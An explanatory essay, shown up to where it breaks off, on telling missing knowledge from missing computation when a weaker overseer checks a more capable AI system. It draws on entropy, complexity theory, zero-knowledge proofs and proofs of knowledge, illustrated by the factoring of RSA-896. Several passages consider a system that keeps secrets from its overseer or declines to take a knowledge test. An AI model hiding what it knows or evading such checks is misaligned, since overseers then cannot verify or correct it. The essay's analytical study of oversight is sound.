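# Is there a sharp line between missing knowledge and missing computation in AI oversight?

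## Lacking a fact and lacking the time to work it out

AI oversight means judging what an AI system says and does, and correcting it when it goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, a team, or a weaker AI model that its developers trust more. Oversight gets hard when the system is more capable than the overseer, who must then judge claims it could not have produced itself. The overseer can fall short in two ways, which may be harder to separate than they seem. It may lack a fact, or it may have every fact it needs but lack the computing power or time to derive the answer. The difference seems to matter in practice, because the usual ways to supply missing facts are sensors, inspections and witnesses, and none of these helps someone who is stuck on a calculation.

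### A coin and a number

Suppose an AI system tosses a fair coin where the overseer cannot see it, and reports heads. However much time and computing power the overseer spends analyzing the report, the probability that the coin landed heads won't change, because it depends only on how honest the system is.

RSA-896 is a 270-digit integer that RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, made by multiplying two secret primes. It published the number in the early 2000s as a challenge to recover them. (The RSA encryption scheme is safe only as long as this is hard.) A whole number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone who had RSA-896 had, in a sense, its factors, but for more than two decades nobody outside RSA Laboratories could name them. The Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the number on September 19 with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published both primes,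 each 135 digits long, in *RSA-896* (2026). Anyone can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

Finding the primes took much more computation. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously. The run used no new data, and all the information that determined the answer had been public from the start.

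### Entropy, polynomial time and the two gaps

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies a measure for the coin. It starts from surprise: a statement with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so that the likelier the statement, the less anyone learns from it. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the same formula through the philosophy of logic, where it will cause trouble below. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible answers to a question X:

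H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Conditional entropy, H(X | E), is the average entropy that remains once someone has the evidence E. A witness who reports the fair coin's toss correctly nine times in ten reduces the entropy from one bit to about 0.47. A perfect camera reduces it to zero, which means that the evidence leaves only one answer with a nonzero probability.

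The formula has no term for the work of getting from E to X. For example, the conditional entropy of the factors of RSA-896, given the number, was zero on both September 18 and September 20, 2026.

That work requires complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources a problem takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) introduces it through rates of growth. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra digit doubles the work. Theorists call a method efficient, or say that it runs in polynomial time, when the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. Multiplication is efficient in this sense. The fastest known method of factoring an n-digit number takes about 2 to the power of the cube root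 of n steps, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ but eventually outgrows every polynomial.

The convention is useful partly because it hardly depends on the details of the machine. It also has well-known oddities. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though it is useless, and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient even though it would be quick on any input of ordinary length.

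Polynomial time cannot by itself define what the overseer of RSA-896 was missing, for two reasons. First, it describes how the number of steps grows across a whole family of questions, whereas an overseer usually faces one question of a fixed size. Aaronson's example is chess. Perfect play on the ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore technically polynomial, but far too many to carry out. Second, hardness is mostly conjecture. Nobody has proved that factoring lies beyond polynomial time, or settled the broader question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI did prove an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026, showing that some polynomials have no efficient circuit built from additions and multiplications, as the journalist 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.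 An Oxford researcher cited in the same report thinks P versus NP itself will still need new methods.

So the definition has to refer to a budget, meaning the computation, time or money that an observer can spend on a question. With X for the answer and E for the evidence the overseer holds:

- An *information gap* exists when H(X | E) > 0. The evidence leaves the answer open, and no amount of computation on it would yield the answer.
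- A *computation gap* exists when H(X | E) = 0 and deriving X from E costs more than the overseer's budget.

Computation gaps therefore depend on the overseer and the date, as factoring records show. In 2020 the record was 829 bits and took a few months of computing, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). RSA-896 was factored 16 days later, on what Ivezic (2026) describes as idle GPUs in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Better methods narrow these gaps as much as more hardware does. By November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, had found a more efficient way to factor 1024-bit keys, though keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper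 to Attack*). No such progress will ever reveal how the unseen coin landed.

The word "costs" in the definition causes a problem. A two-line program that prints the prime factors of RSA-896 runs in an instant, and in the mathematician's sense of "exists" it existed long before Weis. If the definition counted only the computation used by the most efficient possible program, no single question with a short answer would ever require much. It has to count the computation needed by methods that the overseer has, or could find within its budget. That is a sensible repair, but it makes a definition that looked purely computational depend on what the overseer knows.

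### Evidence that the overseer could buy

A harder case falls between the coin and the number. Suppose an AI system reports that the ground under a disused factory is contaminated. The overseer has no soil sample, but a drilling crew could take one next week for $20,000.

By the definitions this is an information gap, since the overseer's evidence doesn't settle the answer. H(X | E) is positive, and H(X | E, E′) is zero once the overseer adds the sample E′. For the overseer, though, it is a lot like the factoring problem, because there is a known procedure for getting the answer and the obstacle is the cost. The overseer could have spent the same $20,000 on computing time.

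The difficulty is clearer when the same evidence is stored in different places. An overseer might need one page from ten million pages of company records to settle a question about fraud. If the records are on its own disk but it has no time to read them, its evidence determines the answer and it faces a computation gap. If they are in an archive that charges a cent a page, it faces an information gap. The pages and the answer are the same in both cases, and the cost could be too.

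The definitions above count only what the overseer already has as evidence. A looser definition would count everything within reach and treat fetching it as part of the computation. The archive and the disk would then come out alike, which seems right. But "within reach" needs a spending limit, and any limit would be arbitrary. With a large enough budget, almost anything that left a trace is within reach, including the coin, if someone can still recover a fingerprint or a recording. The stricter definitions stay exact, but they put some gaps that money can close in the same class as gaps that nothing can close. Gaps that money can close matter for AI because a model's latent knowledge (what its internal computation represents about the world, whether or not the model reports it) may come from data that its overseer could also have collected, but at a cost no overseer would pay.

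### Why the usual theories leave no room for a computation gap

The definition of a computation gap needs two separate theories, one to establish that the entropy is zero and another to measure how much computation the answer takes. It needs both because the standard theories of knowledge and probability assume an agent who never has to calculate.

In the common formal model of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits their evidence. Arithmetic is true in all possible worlds, so the model implies that everyone already knows the factors of very large numbers such as RSA-896. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, because anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Probability theory has the same feature, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

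Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, reprinted 2012) discusses a case from the statistician Leonard Savage in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The theory of personal probability, which treats probabilities as a person's own degrees of belief, requires the bettor to work out the digit, even if doing so costs more than the bet could win. Hacking proposes a looser idea of possibility, in which something is possible for a person unless they know it to be false. He also allows that someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without having inferred q. The bettor may then give each of the ten digits a one in ten chance, and start computing only if the stakes justify it.

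This is a much more believable bettor. But once probabilities may reflect unfinished thinking, as in Hacking's version, the digit of π has an entropy of about 3.3 bits for this bettor, just as a hidden ten-sided die would. We can no longer tell from the probabilities alone whether the bettor lacks a fact or lacks the time to work it out. Classical probability kept the two apart only by treating the digit as already known.

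The logician Jaakko Hintikka found the same problem in logic. If a conclusion follows from some premises, then the statement "if these premises, then this conclusion" is true in every possible world. Its probability is therefore 1, and by the formula for surprise it carries no information. This implies that proofs never provide new information, a problem Hintikka called the scandal of deduction. Some philosophers had accepted this and said that a theorem can be new only psychologically. Hintikka instead distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information is the classical kind, which deduction never increases and which no procedure can compute in general. Surface information is computable, and it grows when a proof introduces new individuals into the argument, as a geometer does by drawing an extra line.

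Hintikka's distinction falls in the wrong place for an account of oversight. D'Agostino and Floridi note that his two quantities coincide in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", because a mechanical procedure (writing out the truth table) settles every question. That procedure is impractical for large problems, since sixty basic statements already need more than 10¹⁸ rows. Factoring RSA-896 can be written as a problem of this sort, with one true-or-false statement for each binary digit of the primes. By Hintikka's measure, then, Weis's 30 GPU-years produced no new information of either kind. The measure separates what a machine could eventually compute from what no machine could compute at all, and the problems an overseer faces are nearly always well within the first category.

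D'Agostino and Floridi's own proposal suits limited reasoners better. They look at how often a proof must temporarily assume something that the premises do not contain and work out what follows. Reasoning that never does this is uninformative in a strict sense, and a machine can carry it out in quadratic time. Allowing these assumptions to be nested, up to a fixed depth, gives a series of stronger logics that together approach full classical logic. Each is still tractable, but greater depth takes more computation. The depth an overseer can reach therefore depends on how much computation it has available, and there is no depth at which deduction suddenly becomes hard.

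Aaronson reaches a similar view with a different argument. He says the most obvious obstacle to a theory of knowledge without omniscience is "the lack of a sharp boundary" between what people know at once and what they could know after hard thought. An example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker adds to the difficulty. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, and far fewer can produce the prime factors of 1591, yet the two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether most people know the factors. Aaronson suggests asking which methods a person has for answering whole families of questions. Someone can then have a fast method for multiplying and none for factoring, without paradox. The idea is close to the computational notion of knowledge used in zero-knowledge proofs, where knowledge is whatever lets a party compute what it could not feasibly compute before.

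The proposal works best where the questions grow without limit. Aaronson acknowledges that it is weaker for single questions, which may belong to many families. For example, whether 432,150 is composite is hard for a person to decide when treated as a question about large numbers in general, but trivial when treated as one about numbers ending in zero, so whether someone knows the answer depends on noticing the zero. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and may only have found a limiting case in which it is manageable.

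### Three ways for the line to be sharp

"Sharp" can mean several things here, and a line may be sharp in one sense but not another. In the weakest sense, a line is sharp if it has an exact definition. Entropy meets this standard because it is either zero or positive. But the line is exact only when the case is fully described, including the overseer's starting probabilities, the evidence it counts as its own, the methods it can use and its budget. Reasonable people could specify several of these differently.

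Even exact definitions may be little help in sorting real cases. Cameras fail and records contain errors, so evidence about the physical world almost never reduces entropy to exactly zero. Taken literally, the definitions would therefore make nearly every practical question an information gap, including whether a bridge design is safe, where most of the difficulty may lie in the engineering calculation. It can also be hard to tell which kind of gap a case involves. A sudoku with too few printed digits has several solutions, and no amount of thought will show which one the setter had in mind. One more digit may leave a single solution, which computation alone can find. On large grids, checking whether a second solution exists can be as hard as solving the puzzle, so an overseer may lack the computation to learn which gap it faces.

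Whether an overseer lacks a fact or the time to work it out does not always determine which method it should use to check a claim. With RSA-896, the overseer can ask the system for the primes and multiply them. It doesn't need to trust the system, because checking the answer takes almost no computation. With the coin, it has nothing comparable to ask for, and a longer explanation of why the coin landed heads adds no evidence. But many computation gaps have no answer that is as easy to check as a factorization. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a system that had worked this out couldn't show it with a short list of moves, since a winning plan needs a reply to everything Black might try. An overseer could have all the relevant facts there and still need some way to test the claim other than checking a finished answer.

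## What zero-knowledge proofs count as knowledge

An overseer can often test a claim of this kind by questioning the system that makes it. Cryptographers worked out the theory of such questioning in the 1980s because they wanted one computer to convince another of something without revealing a secret. They had to define what it means for a message to reveal something, and their definition separates knowledge from information.

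In an ordinary proof, the prover writes down an argument and the reader checks it alone. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares this to a proof in a book and proposes a second kind, more like a proof explained in class, where the audience can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that is limited to polynomial time but can toss coins. If the claim is true, an honest prover should convince the verifier with high probability (completeness). If the claim is false, no prover should be able to convince the verifier, except with very small probability (soundness). The verifier has to trust that its own coin tosses are random, but it doesn't have to trust the prover.

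A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs of 50 points are *not* isomorphic. There are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ renumberings to rule out, and when Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson wrote *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, nobody knew of a short written proof that would work for every such pair. Their verifier picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, renumbers its points at random, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are, the renumbered copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess and would pass the test 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

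According to *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007), interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover, exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe this includes far more problems than short written proofs can cover.

### Proving that two graphs match

The opposite claim, that graphs G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, has an obvious written proof: the renumbering φ that turns G₀ into G₁. The trouble is that the verifier then has φ too. Goldreich and colleagues designed a protocol that convinces the verifier and keeps φ secret. Each round has four steps:

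1. The prover picks a new random renumbering π, applies it to G₁ and sends the resulting graph, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and asks the prover to match H with either G₀ or G₁.
3. For G₁, the prover sends π. For G₀, it sends the single renumbering that has the effect of φ followed by π.
4. The verifier applies this renumbering to the graph it asked about and checks that the result is H.

For example, let G₀ have four points and the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, and let φ send 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3. Then G₁ has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. If π sends 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 3, 4, 2, then H has the lines 3–2, 2–1 and 1–4. When the verifier asks about G₁, the prover reveals π. When the verifier asks about G₀, the prover reveals the renumbering that turns G₀ into H, which sends 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 2, 1, 4. Either answer alone is just a random renumbering. The verifier could work out φ from both answers,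 so the prover never gives both for the same H.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them. A cheating prover has to send H before the verifier tosses its coin, so it passes a round with probability at most ½. The tosses are independent, so its chance of passing k rounds is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and less than one in a trillion for 40. *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols* (Haber, 1987) also gives the figure 2⁻ᵏ.

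### The simulator

It is less obvious that the verifier learns nothing about φ. Goldreich and colleagues prove this by constructing a *simulator*, an efficient procedure that produces, without the prover's help, what the verifier would see.

The simulator doesn't have φ, so it starts each round by guessing which graph the verifier will ask about. It renumbers that graph at random and gives the result to the verifier's program as H. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer and keeps the round, because it made H from that graph. If the guess was wrong, it discards the round, resets the verifier's program to its state before the round, and tries again.

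The simulation also works for dishonest verifiers, which might ignore the coin and choose their question by studying H. Since the graphs are isomorphic, a random copy of one has exactly the same distribution as a random copy of the other, so H contains no clue about the simulator's guess. The guess is therefore right half the time whatever the verifier does. A round takes two attempts on average, so 20 rounds take about 40. The rounds that the simulator keeps have exactly the same probability distribution as a real conversation.

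A recording of the conversation is useless as evidence to anyone else, because the simulator could have made it. The verifier is convinced only because it knows that H arrived before it tossed the coin.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper, state the general definition. Let x be a particular true claim. A protocol is *zero-knowledge* if for every polynomial-time verifier V\*, honest or not, there is a polynomial-time simulator S such that

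S(x) ≈ everything V\* sees when it talks to the prover about x

where ≈ means that the two distributions are indistinguishable. Anything the verifier could do with the real conversation it could also do with the simulator's output, which it could have produced alone. So it gains nothing except the assurance that x is true. The definition also allows for whatever the verifier knew beforehand, including what it has kept from earlier conversations. The simulator gets the same extra material and has to match what the verifier sees given that material.

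The wine-tasting test shows why the definition has to cover dishonest verifiers. An honest verifier is told only which graph it picked, which it already knew. A dishonest one could send a graph it found elsewhere, and the prover would tell it which of the two original graphs that graph matches. The verifier may have had no feasible way to find that out on its own.

### Information without knowledge, and knowledge without information

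From the start, the theory of zero-knowledge proofs distinguished between an unseen event and a hard calculation. In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues contrasted their approach with the theory that leads to logical omniscience, which deals with events that only some people witnessed, such as a coin toss. They wanted to study the reverse situation, where the object is public but computing resources are limited. They treated knowledge as always relative to those resources.

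In *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity* (1997), Goldreich and Petrank illustrate the result with a series of messages from a prover with unlimited computing power to a polynomial-time verifier. They assume that factoring is infeasible. In the table, N is an n-bit number that both parties have, and it is the product of two primes of equal length.

| The prover sends | Information | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
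| A random string of n bits | n bits | None |
| A string of n ones | None | None |
| The prime factors of N | None | A lot, up to about n/2 bits |
| A random "disguised non-square" for N | About n − 2 bits | At most 1 bit, even if the prover sends many |
| One bit of the square root, modulo N, of a number the verifier chooses | None | At most 1 bit per answer, but n answers are enough to factor N |

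A random string contains no knowledge, because the verifier could have produced one by tossing coins. The factors of a number N contain no information beyond N itself, because N determines them, but they let the verifier do things it couldn't do before.

If N = 21, a square number that shares no factor with N always leaves a remainder of 1, 4 or 16 when divided by N. A quick test that doesn't use the prime factors of N can reject some of the other remainders as non-squares, but it also passes 5, 17 and 20, which are the disguised non-squares. For a large N, theorists believe that nobody can efficiently tell disguised non-squares from squares without the factors. A prover who sends 17 has therefore told the verifier something, though not much, since a verifier who picked at random among the numbers that pass the test would get a non-square half the time. A second disguised non-square adds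 nothing, because the verifier can make its own by multiplying 17 by a square. For example, 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves a remainder of 5.

Measuring knowledge in bits took two attempts. The first, in the 1985 paper, scored a protocol by how closely a simulator could reproduce the real conversation. If the distance between the two was at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the prover gave away at most k bits. Goldreich and Petrank explain why its inventors dropped this measure. Suppose a prover reveals a path through every point of a graph half the time, and otherwise sends nothing. Such a path can be very hard to find, but a simulator that never sends anything is right half the time, so the prover scores one bit. A prover that only confirms that a path exists gets the same score, although it gives away far less.

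They propose three replacements:

- The *oracle* measure counts the yes-or-no answers that a simulator needs from an all-knowing helper.
- The *fraction* measure gives the simulator no help but lets most of its runs fail. If a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them are good, the prover gives away at most k bits. The good runs, taken by themselves, have to look like the real conversation. The prover with the path now scores high, because half of the good runs must contain a path.
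- The *hint* measure is the length of the shortest fixed note about x that would let a simulator succeed.

The first two measures always agree to within a few bits, which is some reason to think they measure something real. The hint measure can be far larger. Goldreich and Petrank describe a protocol that cannot be simulated with a hint of polynomial length, even though the prover sends only a single bit. They reject the measure partly because nobody should be able to gain more bits of knowledge than they receive.

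In the graph protocol, suppose the prover saves time by sending 20 graphs H at once, and the verifier replies with 20 questions. The simulator then has to guess all 20 questions together, which it manages once in 2²⁰ runs, so by the fraction measure the protocol reveals at most 20 bits. If the rounds run one after another, the protocol reveals none, because the simulator can redo each failed round separately.

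### Extra computing power or extra information

None of these definitions depends on why the prover can do something that the verifier cannot. Goldreich and colleagues note that the prover's advantage may be greater computing power or extra information about the input. In the graph protocol, the prover could be a supercomputer that searched for φ, or a laptop whose owner made G₁ by scrambling G₀ and recorded how. The messages have the same distribution in both cases, so one simulator works for both. Vadhan observes that the computationally unlimited prover mainly interests complexity theorists, while cryptographic applications use the efficient prover with extra information.

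The extra information here is of a special kind, because the verifier could work out a suitable renumbering from the two graphs if it had enough time. The example therefore doesn't show that extra information and extra computation are the same thing in general. The laptop's owner has a stored answer to a hard computation. The verifier faces a computation gap whichever prover it meets, and the provers differ only in how they got φ.

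The four-point example also contains a real information gap. G₀ is a chain, and a chain looks the same from both ends, so two different renumberings turn G₀ into G₁. No amount of computation on the graphs will show which renumbering the prover has. The protocol doesn't reveal it either, because π scrambles both renumberings in the same way.

The random string is a harder case, and it matters more for oversight. It counts as zero knowledge because the verifier could have produced an equally typical string. But if the string records the last 100 tosses of a coin in another room, a typical string is useless and the verifier needs the correct one. The message scores zero only if the tosses are part of the conversation. If we treat the record as fixed beforehand, as part of the prover's private input, the simulator has to reproduce that exact record, which it does with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the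 fraction measure, the same message then contains 100 bits of knowledge. Whoever applies the theory has to decide which description fits the case.

An informal illustration in the 1985 paper conflates missing knowledge with missing computation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a journalist deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the journalist could have typed out the same conversation at home, the call is worthless. If the typed version would be right with probability one in four, the call is worth at most two bits. But the journalist usually lacks a fact about the crime, which a faster computer wouldn't supply.

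### What it takes to know a secret

Nobody learns anything from a proof that a particular input has a property that every input has, such as a proof that RSA-896 has prime factors. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, argued that in such cases it is worth proving instead that the prover *knows* the factors. Their intended use was a smart card that establishes its owner's identity by proving that it knows a secret number without revealing it, so that a dishonest shop could not copy the number as it could a password.

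They then had to define what it means for a program to know something. They point out that a program may not be "aware" of what it knows, since the secret might be in an inaccessible part of its code or emerge only when someone combines the results of many runs. They therefore define knowledge by what an outsider can get from the program. A prover knows a secret if an *extractor*, an efficient procedure that can reset and rerun the prover, can obtain the secret from it. The extractor only has to run the prover, and reading the secret from its code is a separate problem.

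The graph protocol has a simple extractor. It lets the prover send H, asks for the match with G₀ and records the answer. Then it resets the prover to the moment after it sent H and asks for the match with G₁. In the four-point example, the first answer maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 2, 1, 4, and the second maps them to 1, 3, 4, 2. Applying the first and then undoing the second maps them to 2, 4, 1, 3, which is φ.

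A verifier in a live conversation can't do this, because it gets only one answer for each H. The same protocol can therefore prove that the prover knows φ without revealing anything about it. The overseer of an AI system may be better placed than an ordinary verifier, since it can often rerun a saved copy of the system from the same point.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, found a flaw in the early definitions, which required nothing of the extractor unless the prover convinced the verifier reasonably often. They tied the extractor's running time to the prover's success instead. If the prover convinces the verifier with probability p, the extractor has to find the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

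|x|ᶜ / (p − κ)

where |x| is the length of the input and c is a constant. The *knowledge error*, κ, is roughly the chance that a prover who knows nothing gets through anyway. For one round of the graph protocol, κ is ½. A prover who always succeeds therefore gives up φ within 2|x|ᶜ steps, and one who succeeds 51% of the time may take 100|x|ᶜ. Repeating the round m times brings the knowledge error down to about 2⁻ᵐ. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, later offered a version with a strict time limit, because this one relies on the average running time.

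Proofs of knowledge also fix the wine-tasting test. Before the prover says which graph H matches, the verifier must prove that it already knows how H was made. A dishonest verifier that got H from elsewhere can't do this, and an honest one learns nothing new from the prover's answer.

The two groups disagree about provers with unlimited computing power. Feige and colleagues exclude them, arguing that such a prover "knows everything about its inputs by definition". On this view, enough computing power closes every computation gap, leaving only missing facts. Bellare and Goldreich strongly disagree. They measure what a prover demonstrates in the conversation by what an extractor can get from it, so they think it makes sense to say that an unlimited machine knows one thing and not another.

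The dispute is mostly about whose limits should count. Bellare and Goldreich's choice suits oversight better, because an overseer wants to know what it can obtain from a system more capable than itself. But their definition only covers a secret that the system has proved it holds, in a test designed for that secret. If the system fails the test or refuses to take it, the definition gives no reason to think the system doesn't know the secret.

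### Secrets that are absent and secrets that are locked

Since the theory treats extra computing power and extra information alike, one might infer that it has no line between them. That would be a mistake. The line is in the symbol ≈, which Goldwasser and colleagues define in three ways:

- In *perfect* zero-knowledge, the simulated and real conversations have identical distributions.
- In *statistical* zero-knowledge, they are so close that even an observer with unlimited computing time couldn't tell them apart from a polynomial number of samples.
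- In *computational* zero-knowledge, an observer with polynomial time can't tell them apart, but a more powerful one might.

The simulator has to be efficient in all three. They differ in how powerful an observer the secret is safe from.

The graph protocol is perfect, while the coloring protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, as Vadhan presents it, is computational. The prover claims that it can color the points of a graph with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. It shuffles the three colors at random, locks the color of each point in a box and sends all the boxes. The verifier chooses a line, and the prover unlocks the boxes at its two ends. The verifier sees two different random colors, which it could have made up. If no valid coloring exists, at least one line has ends of the same color, and the verifier eventually finds it over repeated rounds. With 1,000 lines,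 about 13,800 rounds reduce a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection to one in a million. Any claim that has a short, checkable proof can be translated into a claim about coloring, so all such claims have zero-knowledge proofs if secure encryption exists.

On a computer, the prover replaces each box with an encrypted commitment to a color, which it can later open but not change. If the graph has several valid colorings, then before the conversation no amount of computation would let the verifier work out which one the prover has. Afterwards, the verifier has a full set of commitments that determine the coloring, apart from the names of the colors, and only the difficulty of breaking the encryption keeps the coloring secret. The protocol has turned an information gap into a computation gap. A verifier who stores the messages might open them years later with better hardware or methods,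 much as Weis did with RSA-896. That can't happen with the graph-matching protocol, because its messages never contained the secret.

Vadhan points out that no commitment can be secure against both a prover and a verifier with unlimited computing power. If the verifier could not open a commitment alone with any amount of computing power, a powerful enough prover could open it to any color and so "prove" false statements. An overseer that is weaker than the system it questions should therefore prefer commitments that bind the prover unconditionally, even though they protect the system's secrets less well.

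The versions very probably differ in what they can prove, too. Fortnow, in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge*, showed that if a type of claim has a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof, then the opposite claim has a short interactive proof. His method runs the simulator on a false claim. If two graphs are not isomorphic, the simulator for the matching protocol still produces conversations that look valid, but each H now fits only one of the graphs. A powerful prover can therefore look at H and name the simulator's guess. Doing so shows that the graphs differ, and the procedure is exactly the wine-tasting test.

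Coloring is NP-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. If there were short interactive proofs that a graph *can't* be colored, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Most theorists think the hierarchy is infinite. So coloring almost certainly has no perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof, although it has a computational one if secure encryption exists. Fortnow calls this "good evidence" that the versions differ, but it isn't a proof, because nobody has ruled out the collapse.

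Measuring knowledge in bits shows the same contrast between the computational and statistical senses. Goldreich and Petrank note that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then every claim with an interactive proof has one that reveals zero bits in the computational sense. The computational measure therefore cannot distinguish types of claim. In the statistical sense, theorists expect that many claims have no interactive proof that reveals zero bits.

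Vadhan describes two later results that bring the theory even closer to the distinction between information and computation. The first is that telling which of two efficient random processes has more entropy is a complete problem for statistical zero-knowledge, meaning that it has a statistical zero-knowledge proof and every other problem with such a proof can be translated into it. The second is that every problem with a computational zero-knowledge proof splits into a part with a statistical zero-knowledge proof and a set of cases that can be used to build a form of one-way function. The first result also extends the point about large sudokus. Some of the problems that translate into comparing entropies seem hard, so finding out how much information is missing must be hard in general.

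### Feasible for a particular overseer

These results have little bearing on any one overseer. Polynomial time is as poor a guide here as it was with RSA-896, and the conditions on indistinguishability apply only to sufficiently long inputs. A conversation could save the verifier n¹⁰ steps of work, or 10³⁰ steps when n is 1,000, and still be zero-knowledge, because the simulator is allowed to take those steps itself. Conversely, the 20 rounds played at once revealed up to 20 bits, but an ordinary laptop could simulate them in about a million attempts. A simulator could also have the factors of RSA-896 written into it.

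Goldwasser and colleagues say in a footnote to the 1985 paper that their definitions would work with any time bound. We could therefore fix the problem by setting the bound to the overseer's actual budget, as the definition of a computation gap does. Whether the factors of RSA-896 count as knowledge would then depend on the overseer.

This fits oversight much better, but it has a drawback. A polynomial number of polynomial-time computations still takes polynomial time, which helps explain why a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when the parties repeat it. By contrast, computations that each fit within a fixed budget may exceed it together, so an overseer might be able to simulate any one of its conversations with an AI system within its budget but not a hundred of them.

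## How much a limited observer can learn from the same data

How random data looks also depends on how much computation the observer can do. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. Suppose an AI system picks a 256-bit seed by tossing coins and uses a public generator to produce a million bits from it. The seed determines the whole output, so the million bits have an entropy of only 256 bits.

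An observer with unlimited computing power can identify the seed from the first 300 bits by trying all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. The chance that a wrong seed also fits is less than one in ten trillion. The observer can then predict every later bit correctly. An observer limited to polynomial time could see 999,999 bits and still predict the last one practically no better than a coin toss. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this unpredictability is equivalent to the usual requirement for a pseudorandom generator, that no efficient test can tell its output from true coin tosses. Such generators exist if one-way functions do, and programmers use them every day. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the machine-learning library JAX, which makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

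An overseer faces an information gap before it has seen any of the output and a computation gap after it has seen 300 bits, because those bits almost certainly determine the rest. It wouldn't notice the change, since each new bit is as surprising as the last. Giving it the 32-byte seed would remove all the uncertainty in both cases, although the seed carries 256 bits of information before the overseer has seen any output and almost none after 300 bits.

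Cryptographers call the randomness that such data appears to have its *pseudoentropy*. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby define a source as having at least k bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source with at least k bits of true entropy. The generator's output therefore has a million bits of pseudoentropy. Under Yao's definition, a source has at least k bits if no efficient program can compress its output to fewer than k bits, on average, in a form that another efficient program can restore. The two definitions can give different values. Suppose each output came with a short zero-knowledge proof that some seed produces it. A test could check the proof and so recognize the output as one of relatively few possibilities, but the proof wouldn't help anyone compress it.

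### Information that a predictor can use

Pseudoentropy describes the data alone. An overseer usually has a particular question, Y, and some evidence, X, that may help to answer it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear models, or all programs that finish within a minute. A predictor f takes the evidence x and assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Its loss is its surprise at the true answer, −log₂ f\[x\](y). The best average loss that the family can achieve is

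H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[x\](y)]

and *V-information* is the amount by which the evidence lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the best average loss without the evidence. If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities are the same as Shannon's. If V contains only a certain kind of linear model, V-information is the amount of variance that a linear regression explains.

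For example, let X be two fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. It can't predict Y from the two tosses better than by always giving a probability of one half, so X contains no V-information about Y. If we replace the two tosses with a single bit that records whether they differ, the same regression can predict Y with a probability arbitrarily close to certainty, and the V-information rises to one bit.

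The Shannon information was one bit all along. It can never rise through processing, by a theorem called the data processing inequality:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any processing t

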